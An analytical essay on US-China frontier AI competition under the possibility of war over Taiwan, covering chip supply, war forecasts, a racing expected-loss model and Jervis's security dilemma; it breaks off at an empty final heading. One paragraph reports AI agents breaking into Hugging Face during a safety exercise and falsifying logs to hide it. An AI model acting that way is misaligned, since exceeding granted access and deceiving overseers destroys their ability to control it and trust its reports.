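# How states and developers should reason about frontier AI competition when great-power war is possible

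## The competition and the terms needed to discuss it

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence systems at a given time. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them, and both governments regard the technology as a source of national power. Both countries also have nuclear weapons and could go to war with each other, most plausibly over Taiwan, though nobody can say how likely that is. Despite this uncertainty, the governments must decide how fast to advance AI, what to sell each other and what agreements to make. The companies must decide how to train, secure and release their systems. The possibility of war affects all of these decisions, and people who write about them mostly use ideas from the nuclear age, such as deterrence and arms control, only some of which fit AI well.

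### Who competes, and for what

In the United States, the developers, meaning the organisations that train frontier AI, are private companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. As far as outsiders know, the federal government has no comparable system of its own. A president who wants to speed up or slow down the work therefore has to act on companies, through money, export rules, new law or persuasion. Donald Trump has leaned towards persuasion with domestic developers. His executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), told agencies to design a voluntary arrangement under which developers could give the government access to models with advanced hacking ability for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. The same section specifies that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. In October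 he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

China's leading developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu, are also companies, but they have closer ties to the state. Under the government's five-year plan, available in English as EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, companies keep the main role in research spending and decisions about innovation, while officials bring them into national research programmes and give national laboratories the lead on major state missions.

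The American government says it aims to win the AI race. Its public AI site, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, describes a race for global dominance and says that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain the economic and security benefits. *Timeline of Trump White House Actions and Statements on Artificial Intelligence* (Hendrix and Lennett, 2026) traces the same aim through a year of orders on deregulation, minerals, data centres and deals with allies. After his September 2026 summit with President Xi Jinping, Trump told reporters that America was far ahead of China, would stay ahead, and was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

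China's declared aim is harder to put in one phrase. The plan's AI content is mostly about spreading the technology through factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, under the label "AI+". General AI appears in a single clause, as something to explore, in a list that also covers robots and AI agents. In November 2026, Xi likewise called AI an engine of growth and urged its broad application (*Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, 2026). Yet the ambition is large. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) highlights a pledge of "extraordinary measures" to make the country a global leader, and quotes Meicen Sun's recollection that five years earlier Chinese science officials still thought of themselves as catching up. The defence publisher Janes also reads the plan as giving priority to "intelligentised" warfare, in which the Chinese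 armed forces would rely on AI and autonomous systems.

Published aims are only weak evidence of real ones, because governments write them for an audience and neither of these two governments would put a secret programme in a public plan. An American official could read the single clause on general AI as a sign that Beijing has other priorities, or as what Beijing would publish if it wanted to hide its real aims.

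### What frontier AI is made from, and why Taiwan matters twice

Nearly all frontier AI uses deep learning, in which a developer feeds data to a very large network of adjustable numbers and uses computers to change the numbers until the network's output improves. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) explain in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that, for at least a decade, more data and computing power have steadily produced better systems. This makes computing power the key resource. It comes from specialised chips, which developers install by the tens of thousands in data centres that need a great deal of electricity. Chinese planners accordingly want to site new computing capacity and green power together. Developers also need researchers and algorithms. A better algorithm gets more out of the same chips, so it can partly make up for having fewer of them.

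These ingredients differ in how easily one country can keep them from another. Researchers can move, and a spy can copy an algorithm in minutes. Advanced chips are physical goods made in very few factories, so the United States has concentrated on them. It began its broad controls on chip exports to China in October 2022. DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) notes that the plan is the first since those controls began. One of the plan's goals is an "independent, controllable" system of Chinese hardware and software.

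Chinese companies can get around the controls. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued new rules on remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The rules address smuggling and a large grey market in which Chinese companies rent computing power from data centres in third countries, as The Standard's *China's Xi calls for greater international cooperation on AI* describes. Renting allows a Chinese developer to train a model on chips that are, on paper, beyond its reach.

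The supply of these chips depends heavily on one manufacturer. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the processors that developers want but owns no factory to make them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them, along with most of the world's other leading-edge processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML knows how to build. TSMC has begun production in Arizona, but a new plant takes years to build and most of its advanced capacity remains in Taiwan.

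Taiwan is also the most likely place for a war between the two powers. Beijing claims the island, which is a self-governing democracy. Washington arms Taiwan but has long left open whether it would fight for it. Even at his friendly meeting with Trump in November 2026, Xi urged the United States to do the "right thing" on Taiwan if it wanted to avoid major setbacks, as The Straits Times' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026) reported. According to the Chinese account, Trump replied that his country does not support Taiwan's independence. Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* notes that this is the long-standing American wording, and that Beijing would prefer the stronger word "opposes".

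The quarrel over Taiwan is decades older than the chip industry and would exist without it, but AI raises the stakes. A blockade or invasion would probably stop the flow of new chips to American developers, whereas Chinese developers, who already have trouble buying the best ones, would have less to lose. Chips already in data centres would keep working, so computing power would grow more slowly over the following years. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would worsen the existing tension and make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to lead to war. Dependence on the island's chip factories gives both governments a reason to want the island, but also a reason to leave it in peace. The factories are delicate and rely on foreign machines, parts and engineers, so a conqueror could hardly count on capturing them in working order, and China's own industry buys from them as well.

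### The strategic terms

*Deterrence* means keeping another from acting by making the expected harm to them exceed their gain. If a state expects to gain G from an attack, would suffer C from retaliation, and puts the chance of retaliation at p, the threat deters it as long as p × C is greater than G. Because p is the attacker's estimate, a defender has to influence what the attacker believes. A very large C can make up for a small p, which is how a nuclear threat can work even when carrying it out would be suicidal. For example, the Western garrisons in West Berlin could never have held the city against the Soviet army, but Soviet leaders had to consider the risk of a wider war, and they never tried to take the city by force.

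A nuclear threat loses its force if the enemy can destroy the weapons on the ground. A *secure second strike* is a nuclear force that can retaliate even after the enemy has struck first. Missile submarines are the standard example, because an attacker cannot find them. When both sides have such forces, the result is *mutual assured destruction*, in which whichever side starts a nuclear war is also destroyed. The United States and the Soviet Union reached this condition by about the late 1960s. It removes the temptation to strike first, so strategists are alarmed by anything that might bring that temptation back, such as a means of tracking submarines or a missile defence that works.

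Preventive and pre-emptive first strikes are easy to confuse. A state makes a *preventive attack* to stop a rival from becoming stronger, as Israel did in 1981 when it bombed an Iraqi reactor that might one day have produced material for a nuclear bomb. It makes a *pre-emptive attack* because it believes the rival is about to attack. Israel's strike on Egyptian airfields in June 1967 is the standard example, although historians disagree about whether Egypt was about to attack. The distinction matters in law because many lawyers accept a narrow right to strike first against an imminent attack, but few accept a right to strike a rival because its power is growing.

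### AGI and superintelligence

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans at most cognitive tasks. Authors differ on how capable the system must be, and Rendall and colleagues require it to match the most competent humans. A single system that could do the desk work of an accountant, a programmer and a chemist as well as a good professional in each field would meet most definitions. *Superintelligence* is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It would outperform people in science, engineering, persuasion and military planning by the sort of margin that chess programs have long had in chess.

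One of the main disputes in the field is how fast the second might follow the first. AI systems already help with AI research. If better systems speed up the research that produces their successors, progress could keep accelerating, which writers call an *intelligence explosion*. Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas take time to pass through procurement, production and everyday practice before they change anything. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, who gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many have since moved their estimates earlier.

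An intelligence explosion would also blur the line between preventive and pre-emptive strikes. Bombing a rival's data centres to keep it from reaching superintelligence would be preventive, because the rival would not be about to attack. But if the rival's systems were improving week by week, leaders would feel the urgency of pre-emption without the evidence of a coming attack that is supposed to justify a pre-emptive strike.

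On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", wherever they would have written "artificial intelligence". The order's text, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, applies the new name to the same systems as the existing legal definition of AI. The Super Intelligence Force's remit therefore covers AI at any level of capability. Researchers still use "superintelligence", as one word, in its older and much stronger sense.

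### Three questions inside one comparison

People readily compared the AI competition between the United States and China to the nuclear arms race. In both cases, two great powers feared being second to develop a technology that scientists expected to upset the balance between them. Strategists could also draw on existing theory about nuclear weapons. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to acquire AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. Nuclear weapons are also a direct part of the competition, since both countries have them and any war over AI or Taiwan would take place under the threat of their use.

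Even at first sight, the nuclear arms race is a loose analogy for competition over frontier AI. The American state owned the Manhattan Project, whereas companies own frontier AI and sell it to hospitals and banks. Governments could count bombers and missiles, but AI is hard to count, and Rendall and colleagues add that current measures of what a system can do are imprecise and often fail to capture what they are meant to. The larger problem is that the analogy conflates three questions with separate answers.

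One question is whether AI will change who wins wars. Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" assumes it will, and the Chinese army's plans for intelligentised warfare reflect a similar expectation. Some analysts fear that advanced AI could locate hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, which would leave states without a secure second strike. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat even a superintelligence's attempts to find them.

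Whether competition over AI will cause a war is a separate question, because wars start from what leaders believe. Even if Fearon is right that no AI will ever disarm a nuclear power, a government that believed otherwise and saw its rival pulling ahead might strike while it still could, or keep its forces on hair-trigger alert in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues make this point about unfounded fears of a first strike. Conversely, AI could transform warfare during decades in which no war breaks out.

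The remaining question is whether AI could escape control, acting against its developers' intent with nobody able to stop or correct it. Nuclear strategy offers little help here. Its planners worried about accidents and unauthorised launches, but a warhead cannot copy itself or evade its guards. AI systems have already done something like evading their guards on a small scale. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reports that nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide the traces by falsifying logs. People stopped those agents, which were far from superintelligent. A more capable system would pose the same danger whichever country built it, even without a war. Xi had this danger in mind when he told Trump in November that AI must always remain under human control.

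The three worries lead to different policies. Someone who thinks AI will decide the next war wants speed and secrecy. Someone who fears that the competition will start a war wants each side to see what the other is doing. Someone who mainly fears loss of control wants more time and early warning of failures in the other country's laboratories. A government cannot have all of these at once, because the secrecy that protects a lead also hides accidents that a rival would need to know about.

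## War as a possibility: how an unknown probability enters a decision

A government that has to trade speed against safety must decide how much weight to give a possible war. It cannot estimate the probability from past cases, as an insurer does for house fires, because American and Chinese armies have fought each other only once, in Korea, before China had nuclear weapons. Officials and commentators use several substitutes for such an estimate, and they often mistake one for another.

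### Forecasts, contingencies and worst cases

A *forecast* is a judgement of how likely an event is. A *contingency* is an event people prepare for without claiming it is likely, as when a hospital keeps a generator even though it expects the power to stay on. *Worst-case reasoning* means acting as if the most harmful possibility were certain.

People have used the year 2027 in all of these ways. In March 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, then commander of American forces in the Indo-Pacific, warned Congress that China could threaten Taiwan within six years, a period since known as the Davidson window. Two years later William Burns, then CIA director, said that Xi had told his army to be ready to invade by 2027. Many commentators mistook this statement about readiness for evidence of a plan. *Could China Invade Taiwan In 2027?* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that in October 2026 General Ronald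 Clark, who commands the US Army in the Pacific and helped prepare Davidson's testimony, said his command still works towards 2027 as a deadline for being prepared, not as a prediction. *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war* (Liu, 2026) complains that the countdown has led many observers to overstate the danger.

The best-known example of worst-case reasoning comes from Dick Cheney, the American vice president from 2001 to 2009. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Cheney held that if there was a one per cent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were a certainty. That is reasonable when the precaution is easy and harmless. When the precaution is itself dangerous, there is more than one worst case, and avoiding each can require opposite actions, as with losing a war and losing control of AI. Rendall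 and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials who cannot accept falling behind a rival might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control, much as people who said "Better dead than Red" during the Cold War considered defeat worse than nuclear war.

### Published forecasts of a war over Taiwan

The most authoritative recent assessment gives no probability of war. On 18 March 2026, the American intelligence agencies judged that Chinese leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027" and have no fixed timetable for unification (Army Times, 2026). The agencies also wrote that Chinese officials see a high risk that a landing would fail (Liang, *U.S. Intelligence*, 2026). Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, told the Senate that China was building the ability to seize the island but would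 probably seek peaceful reunification. Her remarks also give no probability of war (ODNI, *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, 2026).

The Star's *US says mainland China not planning to attack Taiwan in 2027* (2026) described the assessment as an apparent retreat from the Pentagon's position of late 2025, and noted that the public version did not explain the agencies' reasoning. The retreat may be smaller than it looks, because Army Times reported the Pentagon's earlier position as being that China was preparing to be *able* to win a fight for Taiwan by 2027, which China could do without planning to start one.

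Officials have since pushed back their estimates of when the danger will come by a year or more. In October, anonymous officials told Reuters that an invasion before 2028 was increasingly unlikely, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). They pointed to the purges that have left China's Central Military Commission with two active members, down from seven, and to Beijing's wish to see who wins Taiwan's presidential election in 2028. They expect the risk to rise if the Democratic Progressive Party, which champions the island's separate identity, wins a fourth consecutive term. Taiwan's deputy foreign minister, Chen Ming-chi, said in November that an invasion might be postponed, but that the danger remained and the talk was now of 2028, according to il Giornale's *Navi da guerra, pontoni d'assalto e lo spettro dell'invasione*.

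The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI, wrote in November that the next 24 months could shape relations across the Taiwan Strait for a long time, and that the risk of a quarantine or blockade was growing (United Daily News' *US Report Warns of a Critical 24 Months* summarises the chapter). The Prospect Foundation, a Taiwanese think tank, thinks the American agencies underestimate the danger. It argues that Chinese pressure has pushed the Taiwanese away from integration, so Xi may conclude that force is his only remaining option.

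Numerical estimates come mostly from volunteers. The user casens posted *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (2022) on Metaculus, a website that scores its users on the accuracy of their forecasts. Under the question's terms, an invasion has occurred once China has sent at least 1,000 soldiers to Taiwan to bring the main island under its rule. The page also links to a question about a full-scale blockade. On Manifold, people bet play money on *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has also surveyed experts, and Jared McKinney of the US Air War College cites that survey.

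| Question | Date of the figures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full-scale invasion of Taiwan (Metaculus) | July 2025 | 5% by 2026, 20% by 2028, 30% by 2030, 41% by 2035 |
| Full-scale blockade of Taiwan (Metaculus, linked by casens) | November 2025 | 40% before 2030, 70% before 2035 |
| Full-scale invasion before 2030 (Manifold) | May 2026 | 32% |
| Is an invasion "probable" this decade? (CSIS, in McKinney) | September 2022 | 10% of experts thought so |

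These figures are less comparable than they look. The CSIS result is a share of experts, not a ten per cent chance of invasion. Manifold's market pays out according to Metaculus' ruling, which gives its users good reason to copy the Metaculus forecast, so the agreement between the two is weak confirmation. Only 90 people had answered the blockade question. The Metaculus invasion figures also predate the official assessments of 2026. The forecast probability rises by 15 percentage points between the 2026 and 2028 dates, more than in the five years after 2030, which suggests that forecasters took the 2027 deadline seriously before American officials played it down.

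None of these questions is about a war between the United States and China. An invasion would become one only if American forces fought. Someone who accepted a 30 per cent chance of an invasion by 2030 and guessed a 50 per cent chance of American intervention would put the chance of such a war at 15 per cent, a figure that depends as much on the guess as on the forecast. The forecasters were also not asked how their answers would change if either country pursued AI differently.

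### A chance of war that depends on the choice

Armies and AI programmes affect the chance of war, so those planning them cannot treat it as fixed, the way a family deciding whether to reinforce its house can treat the chance of an earthquake. Davidson acknowledged as much in a November 2026 interview reported in United Daily News' *2027 Approaches*. He said he hoped his warning had been wrong, because that would mean the measures taken since then had worked. These included new American deployments, higher Japanese defence spending and longer military service in Taiwan.

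This makes his warning hard to judge. If 2027 passes without an attack, some readers will conclude that he raised a false alarm and others that deterrence held. The evidence on why Beijing has held back so far is mixed. An Asia Society report of December 2026 found that deterrence of a major attack still works, and in it the retired American officer David Finkelstein listed six possible reasons for China's restraint. According to World Journal's *Asia Society Report: 2027 Is Not Beijing's Deadline*, five concern China itself: it still prefers a peaceful outcome, thinks time is on its side, believes its present pressure is working, fears the political consequences of defeat and doubts its army's ability to fight. The sixth is the prospect of American intervention. If this list is right, much of the chance of war lies outside Washington's control, although China's fear of defeat must depend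 partly on who it would be fighting.

AI policy could make war more or less likely. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a race could raise the risk by speeding up the automation of warfare, which would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. It could also leave both sides confident of winning, because AI's effect on the balance of power is hard to judge and one side might not know that the other had already hacked its systems. But a clear lead might convince Beijing that an attack would fail. Rendall and colleagues also allow that advanced AI could help monitor arms agreements and reduce misperception, though those benefits do not obviously depend on racing.

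### When racing reduces the expected loss

Suppose a government must decide whether to *race*, meaning to advance frontier AI as fast as it can to gain or keep a lead. Let p be the probability of war over a fixed period, say ten years, if it does not race, and let L be the loss from a war fought without a lead. Its expected loss from war without racing is then p·L.

Racing changes the chance of war to p + Δp, where Δp can be positive or negative. If war comes, the lead averts a part of the loss, g, and leaves L − g. Racing also adds Δr to the chance of losing control of AI, at a cost of C. (The chance of losing control that exists in any case is the same under both policies, so it cancels.) The expected loss with racing is therefore

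(p + Δp)·(L − g) + Δr·C.

Racing is the better policy if this is smaller than p·L. Multiplying out the brackets and cancelling p·L gives the condition

**(p + Δp)·g > Δp·L + Δr·C**

The left side is the loss that a lead would prevent in a war, weighted by the chance of war. The right side is the harm racing does by raising the chances of war and of losing control.

The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities. The example uses L = 100, g = 30, p = 0.10 and Δr = 0.01. The table shows what happens if racing makes war slightly more likely (Δp = 0.02) or deters it (Δp = −0.03), with loss of control either as bad as the war or ten times worse.

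| Δp | C | Left side | Right side | Racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.02 | 100 | 3.6 | 3 | narrowly better |
| +0.02 | 1,000 | 3.6 | 12 | worse |
| −0.03 | 100 | 2.1 | −2 | clearly better |
| −0.03 | 1,000 | 2.1 | 7 | worse |

When C is 100 and Δp is 0.02, racing wins by 0.6. If Δp is 0.03, racing loses by 0.1. If racing instead lowers the chance of war by three percentage points, it wins whatever the original chance was. The original chance, p, matters much less. With Δp at 0.02, racing stays ahead as long as p is above 8 per cent, so two officials who put the chance of war at 10 and 30 per cent should give the same advice. The dispute between supporters and opponents of a race is therefore mostly about whether racing raises or lowers the chance of war. Supporters expect a lead to deter war, and opponents expect the pursuit of one to provoke it. The published forecasts estimate p, so they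 do not settle this dispute.

When C is 1,000, the risk of losing control outweighs everything else. With Δp at 0.02, racing is the better choice only if p exceeds 0.38. Racing would have to eliminate the chance of war just to break even if p were 0.10. A reader who finds this too pessimistic can lower Δr instead of C, because only their product affects the result.

The condition omits several things. It assumes that a government that races will get its lead. If the chance of that is only 50%, g effectively falls to 15, and in the example where racing was narrowly favored, its benefit becomes 1.8 against a harm of 3. The condition also ignores the wealth and influence that a lead might bring in peacetime, and it treats the rival's reaction as part of Δp and Δr, whereas models of races with shared danger let the rival choose too. Finally, g may be close to zero if a nuclear war would ruin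 both countries whoever had the better AI. A lead would then have almost no value in fighting a war, and racing could be justified only if it deterred enough wars to outweigh the added risk of losing control.

The same condition shows how worst-case reasoning affects a decision. Treating war as certain sets p to 1. Racing can then no longer make war more likely, so Δp is zero and the condition shrinks to g > Δr·C. Racing wins by 30 to 10 even when C is 1,000. The assumption rules out the possibility that racing causes the war, even though it sounds cautious. An opponent of racing can do the same thing by treating loss of control as certain once a race begins. With Δr at 1, racing loses by a wide margin, even if losing control is no worse than a war.

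### Britain's Ten Year Rule

Governments have also planned on the opposite assumption, that there will be no war. In August 1919 the British cabinet told the armed services to draw up their budgets as if the empire would fight no great war for ten years. In 1928 Winston Churchill, who then ran the Treasury, persuaded ministers to make this a standing assumption, so that the ten years began again every day. They dropped it in March 1932, after Japan had seized Manchuria, but warned that the country still could not afford to spend freely. By then annual defence spending had fallen to roughly £100 million, from over £750 million in 1919–20, when Britain was still paying bills from the First World War. Large-scale rearmament began only in the mid-1930s.

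The 1919 rule correctly forecast ten years without a major war, and peace lasted another ten years after that. The standing version of 1928 renewed the ten-year assumption every day. That assumption was correct until September 1929, ten years before Britain declared war on Germany, and Churchill, who had left office that June, later defended himself on this ground. From then on the assumption was false every day, and nobody could have known it. The 1928 version was worse because it never expired. When a fixed ten-year period ends, somebody has to reconsider the assumption. Ministers promised to review the standing rule each year, but anyone who saw a danger now had to prove it against an official presumption of peace.

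Historians disagree about how much harm the rule did. Its critics blame it for the decline of Britain's shipyards and arms factories, which took so long to rebuild that the country was still weak when it had to face Hitler. Others reply that war debts, the Depression and voters' dislike of armaments would have led to military budget cuts anyway, and that warplanes bought in 1925 would have been useless in 1939. The historian John Ferris has argued that the rule did little to hold back the services in its first years. On balance, the critics have a stronger case about the loss of factories and skilled workers than about the weapons Britain didn't buy, because a country can buy new aircraft in a year or two if it still has an industry able to make them. The same distinction applies to chips and chip factories. A government that expected ten years of peace could safely skip a generation of processors,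 which would soon be out of date anyway, but letting a factory close would be riskier.

The Treasury also treated the chance of war as given, although weak British forces may have emboldened German and Japanese leaders. A planner who always assumes that war is two years away would make the same mistakes in reverse. The expected date can slip each year, from 2027 to 2028 and so on, so no quiet year counts as evidence against the assumption. The preparations may also alarm the other side.

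### Whether such probabilities mean anything

The economist John Maynard Keynes would have objected to this calculation. His 1937 article *The General Theory of Employment* gave the prospect of a European war as an example of something whose probability has no scientific basis for calculation. "We simply do not know," he wrote. A war between nuclear powers competing over frontier AI has even less precedent. On this view, a figure such as 0.10 only disguises ignorance, and it is open to abuse because an official who knows the desired answer can work backwards to the numbers. That worry applies to the example above, where a change of one percentage point reversed the result.

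One reply is that a government has to act anyway. If it races, it acts as though the condition holds, and if it holds back, as though it doesn't, even if nobody writes the numbers down. Writing them down at least lets other people see which number the decision depends on. To use the 8 per cent threshold, the government doesn't need an exact value for the chance of war, only a judgment about whether it is above or below the threshold.

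Forecasting records also answer part of the objection. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that careful amateurs could beat chance on political questions about the coming year or so, but that experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years out. Forecasts for next year therefore deserve more trust than those for 2035. These records don't help with Δp, because only one of the two policies will be carried out, and no one can score an estimate of how much more likely war would have been under the other.

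Another approach is robust decision making, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed. Analysts test each policy against many possible futures and look for one that does acceptably in most of them, rather than the best one under a single set of probabilities. A simple version compares *regrets*. A policy's regret in a given future is how much worse it does than the best policy available in that future. In the four cases in the table, a government that raced when it should have held back would lose up to 8.4, and one that held back when it should have raced would lose up to 4.1. A government that wanted to limit its largest possible regret would therefore hold back, even if it didn't know which case was true.

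The government might do better still with an option that the table does not include. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that by accepting a loss of 1 it could reduce the losses from a war by 15 without changing the chance of war or of losing control. Its expected loss would be 9.5 in every case, against 10 for holding back, and its largest regret would fall to 3.6. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends a similar approach, in which the United States would put avoiding strategic disaster first, whatever course AGI takes, and keep its long-term options open, partly by making its AI industry harder to disrupt. Real resilience measures would involve a larger loss than the 1 assumed here, which was chosen to make the option come out ahead, and a rival might see some of them as threatening.

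The method still relies partly on judgments of probability, because somebody has to choose which futures to include. Racing beats both alternatives in every remaining case if a government drops the two in which C is 1,000, but looks like a terrible choice if the government adds one in which C is a million. A government that leaves out some imaginable disasters has judged them too unlikely to count, while including them all would return it to worst-case reasoning.

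## The security dilemma, and racing a rival who may not be racing

Whether an American push for better AI would deter China or provoke it depends largely on how Beijing interprets the push. The political scientist Robert Jervis developed the standard account of how states misread each other. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) defines the *security dilemma* as the problem that much of what one state does to make itself safer makes others less safe, because no world government protects any of them. Before 1914, for example, Britain needed a navy to protect its shipping, but that navy could also cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies, so it threatened Germany whether or not Britain meant it to.

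### Two models of a rival

In an earlier book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis contrasted two explanations of how wars start. In the *deterrence model*, the danger comes from an aggressor that doubts the other side's strength or will. Concessions encourage the aggressor to ask for more, so its opponents should arm and stand firm. In the *spiral model*, neither state wants a war, but each arms because it fears the other's intentions, and each takes the other's weapons as a reason to buy more. Standing firm then makes the conflict worse, while concessions may ease it.

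A spiral can start from uncertainty alone, so *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) treats the dilemma as the rational foundation of the spiral model. The spiral moves faster when leaders misjudge what the other side knows. They know their own weapons are for defence and assume their rival knows it too, so if the rival objects, they conclude that it must be planning an attack. Jervis gives an example from the 1949 Senate hearings on the NATO treaty. Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which worries only burglars, and Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed that no innocent country had cause to fear it. By that reasoning, any Soviet objection was evidence of plans to attack.

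The opposite mistake, treating an aggressive rival as an insecure one, can be worse. British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of what they believed had caused the First World War. Their policy would have suited an insecure Germany. A rival's build-up fits both models, which recommend opposite responses, and the choice between them depends on the rival's aims, which outsiders find hardest to observe. The spiral model is not always the better guess when two powers arm against each other. Gavin, in *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, recalls being surprised that Jervis himself did not think the security dilemma had caused the Cold War.

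### When a rival's intentions matter

Fear and ambition can both start a race, but only a frightened state would hold back if it knew its rival would too. Jervis compares frightened states to the hunters in a story by Rousseau, who all eat best if they trap a stag together. But a hunter who expects the others to leave to chase rabbits does better to chase one too. Ambitious states are in a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each does best by racing whatever the other does.

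*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses the prisoner's dilemma to describe how supporters of racing see the situation, a view the paper rejects. The table shows the paper's illustrative payoffs to one state next to invented payoffs for a stag hunt.

| What the two states do | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| This state races alone | 4 | 3 |
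| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| This state holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing has the higher payoff whether the rival holds back (4 against 3) or races (2 against 0). Evidence about China's intentions would then make no difference to what Washington should do. Yet Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find that the case for racing usually relies on the assumption that somebody else is racing or soon will be. That assumption affects the choice only if racing alone is worse than mutual restraint, as in the stag hunt. If q is the probability that the rival races, the expected payoff in the stag hunt is 4(1 − q) for holding back and 3(1 − q) + 2q for racing, so holding back is better when q is below one third.

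The threshold depends heavily on the bottom row. If holding back alone were worth 1 instead of 0, a government would do better to hold back until the chance that its rival was racing reached one half. Jervis thinks that fear of being the only one to hold back drives the security dilemma more than anything else, and that states which can survive being cheated can wait to see what others do. He cites the American debate of 1949–50 over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The programme's opponents thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive even if the Soviets got ahead. President Truman sided with its supporters, who thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly be a catastrophe.

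Officials can also bias the comparison by leaving out the possibility of mutual restraint. In 1903 a British army memorandum compared what would happen near the border of Persia and Afghanistan if Britain built a railway there, if Russia did, or if both did. It recommended building but, as Jervis points out, never mentioned that neither might build. An official who considers only an American victory, a Chinese victory and a close race makes the same omission.

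### Four worlds, and where AI fits

The severity of the dilemma depends on two variables. The first is the *offence-defence balance*, meaning whether attacking or defending is easier. When defending is easier, new weapons add more to their owner's safety than they take from anyone else's. The second is whether the means of attack look different from the means of defence. If they do, a peaceful state can buy only defensive ones, and everyone can see that it has. Jervis combines them into four possible worlds, shown here with nuclear examples.

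| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Means look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states behave like aggressors. Example: vulnerable missiles aimed at each other | A mild dilemma: both sides can be fairly safe. Example: well-protected missiles on land |
| **Means look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible and peaceful states must watch for it. Example: missile submarines that an enemy can find | Doubly stable. Example: missile submarines that nobody can find |

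Nuclear weapons reverse the usual meanings of attack and defence. Jervis counts missile defences and submarine-hunting equipment as offensive, because they threaten the other side's second strike. A Chinese planner would have to count an American AI system for intercepting missiles as offensive too, even if Washington sincerely described it as defensive.

Frontier AI belongs in the top row of the table because the same model can be used for defence and attack. A system that finds flaws in its owner's software so they can be repaired can also find flaws in an enemy's. The companies overlap too. The technology park near Beijing that Xi visited in February 2026 displays brain implants for paralysed patients and chips designed for nuclear missiles, according to Enikos' *Το σχέδιο του για να κατακτήσει το μέλλον της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης*, a Greek summary of reporting by the New York Times. But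 much of what a government does around its models is plainly defensive, such as hardening a power grid or stockpiling vaccines. A national programme can therefore look more or less peaceful even if the models in it cannot.

It is harder to choose the column, which depends on whether AI favours attackers or defenders. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who fear that AI will favour attackers, for instance by helping them invent biological weapons. The defender would have to protect a whole population from an attacker who needs only one pathogen that works. Others think that spies would soon copy any advantage. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe have suggested that the balance can shift as both sides invest more. In their account, a modest effort to find software flaws mostly helps the attacker, who is likely to find one that the defender missed, but a very large effort helps the defender, who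 may find and fix nearly all of them.

As long as nuclear forces can survive a first strike, no AI system allows one great power to conquer another, so today's frontier AI fits best in the top right cell, a real but manageable dilemma. Frontier AI would move to the doubly dangerous cell if it became able to disarm a nuclear power. Even then, a greater advantage for attackers might not always make matters worse. In the formal two-state model in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (2024), it leads to better outcomes under certain conditions.

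Leaders act on what they believe, so even unfounded fears about AI matter. Jervis argues that Europe before 1914 would have been doubly stable if its leaders had understood their own weapons. Instead, they believed that attack had a large advantage, so they rushed to mobilise first once war seemed likely. The political scientist Van Evera considers controlling such illusions the more urgent problem. Jervis also argues that ignorance made the 1950s safer, because leaders did not realise how exposed their bombers and missiles were.

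### Why AI programmes are hard to read

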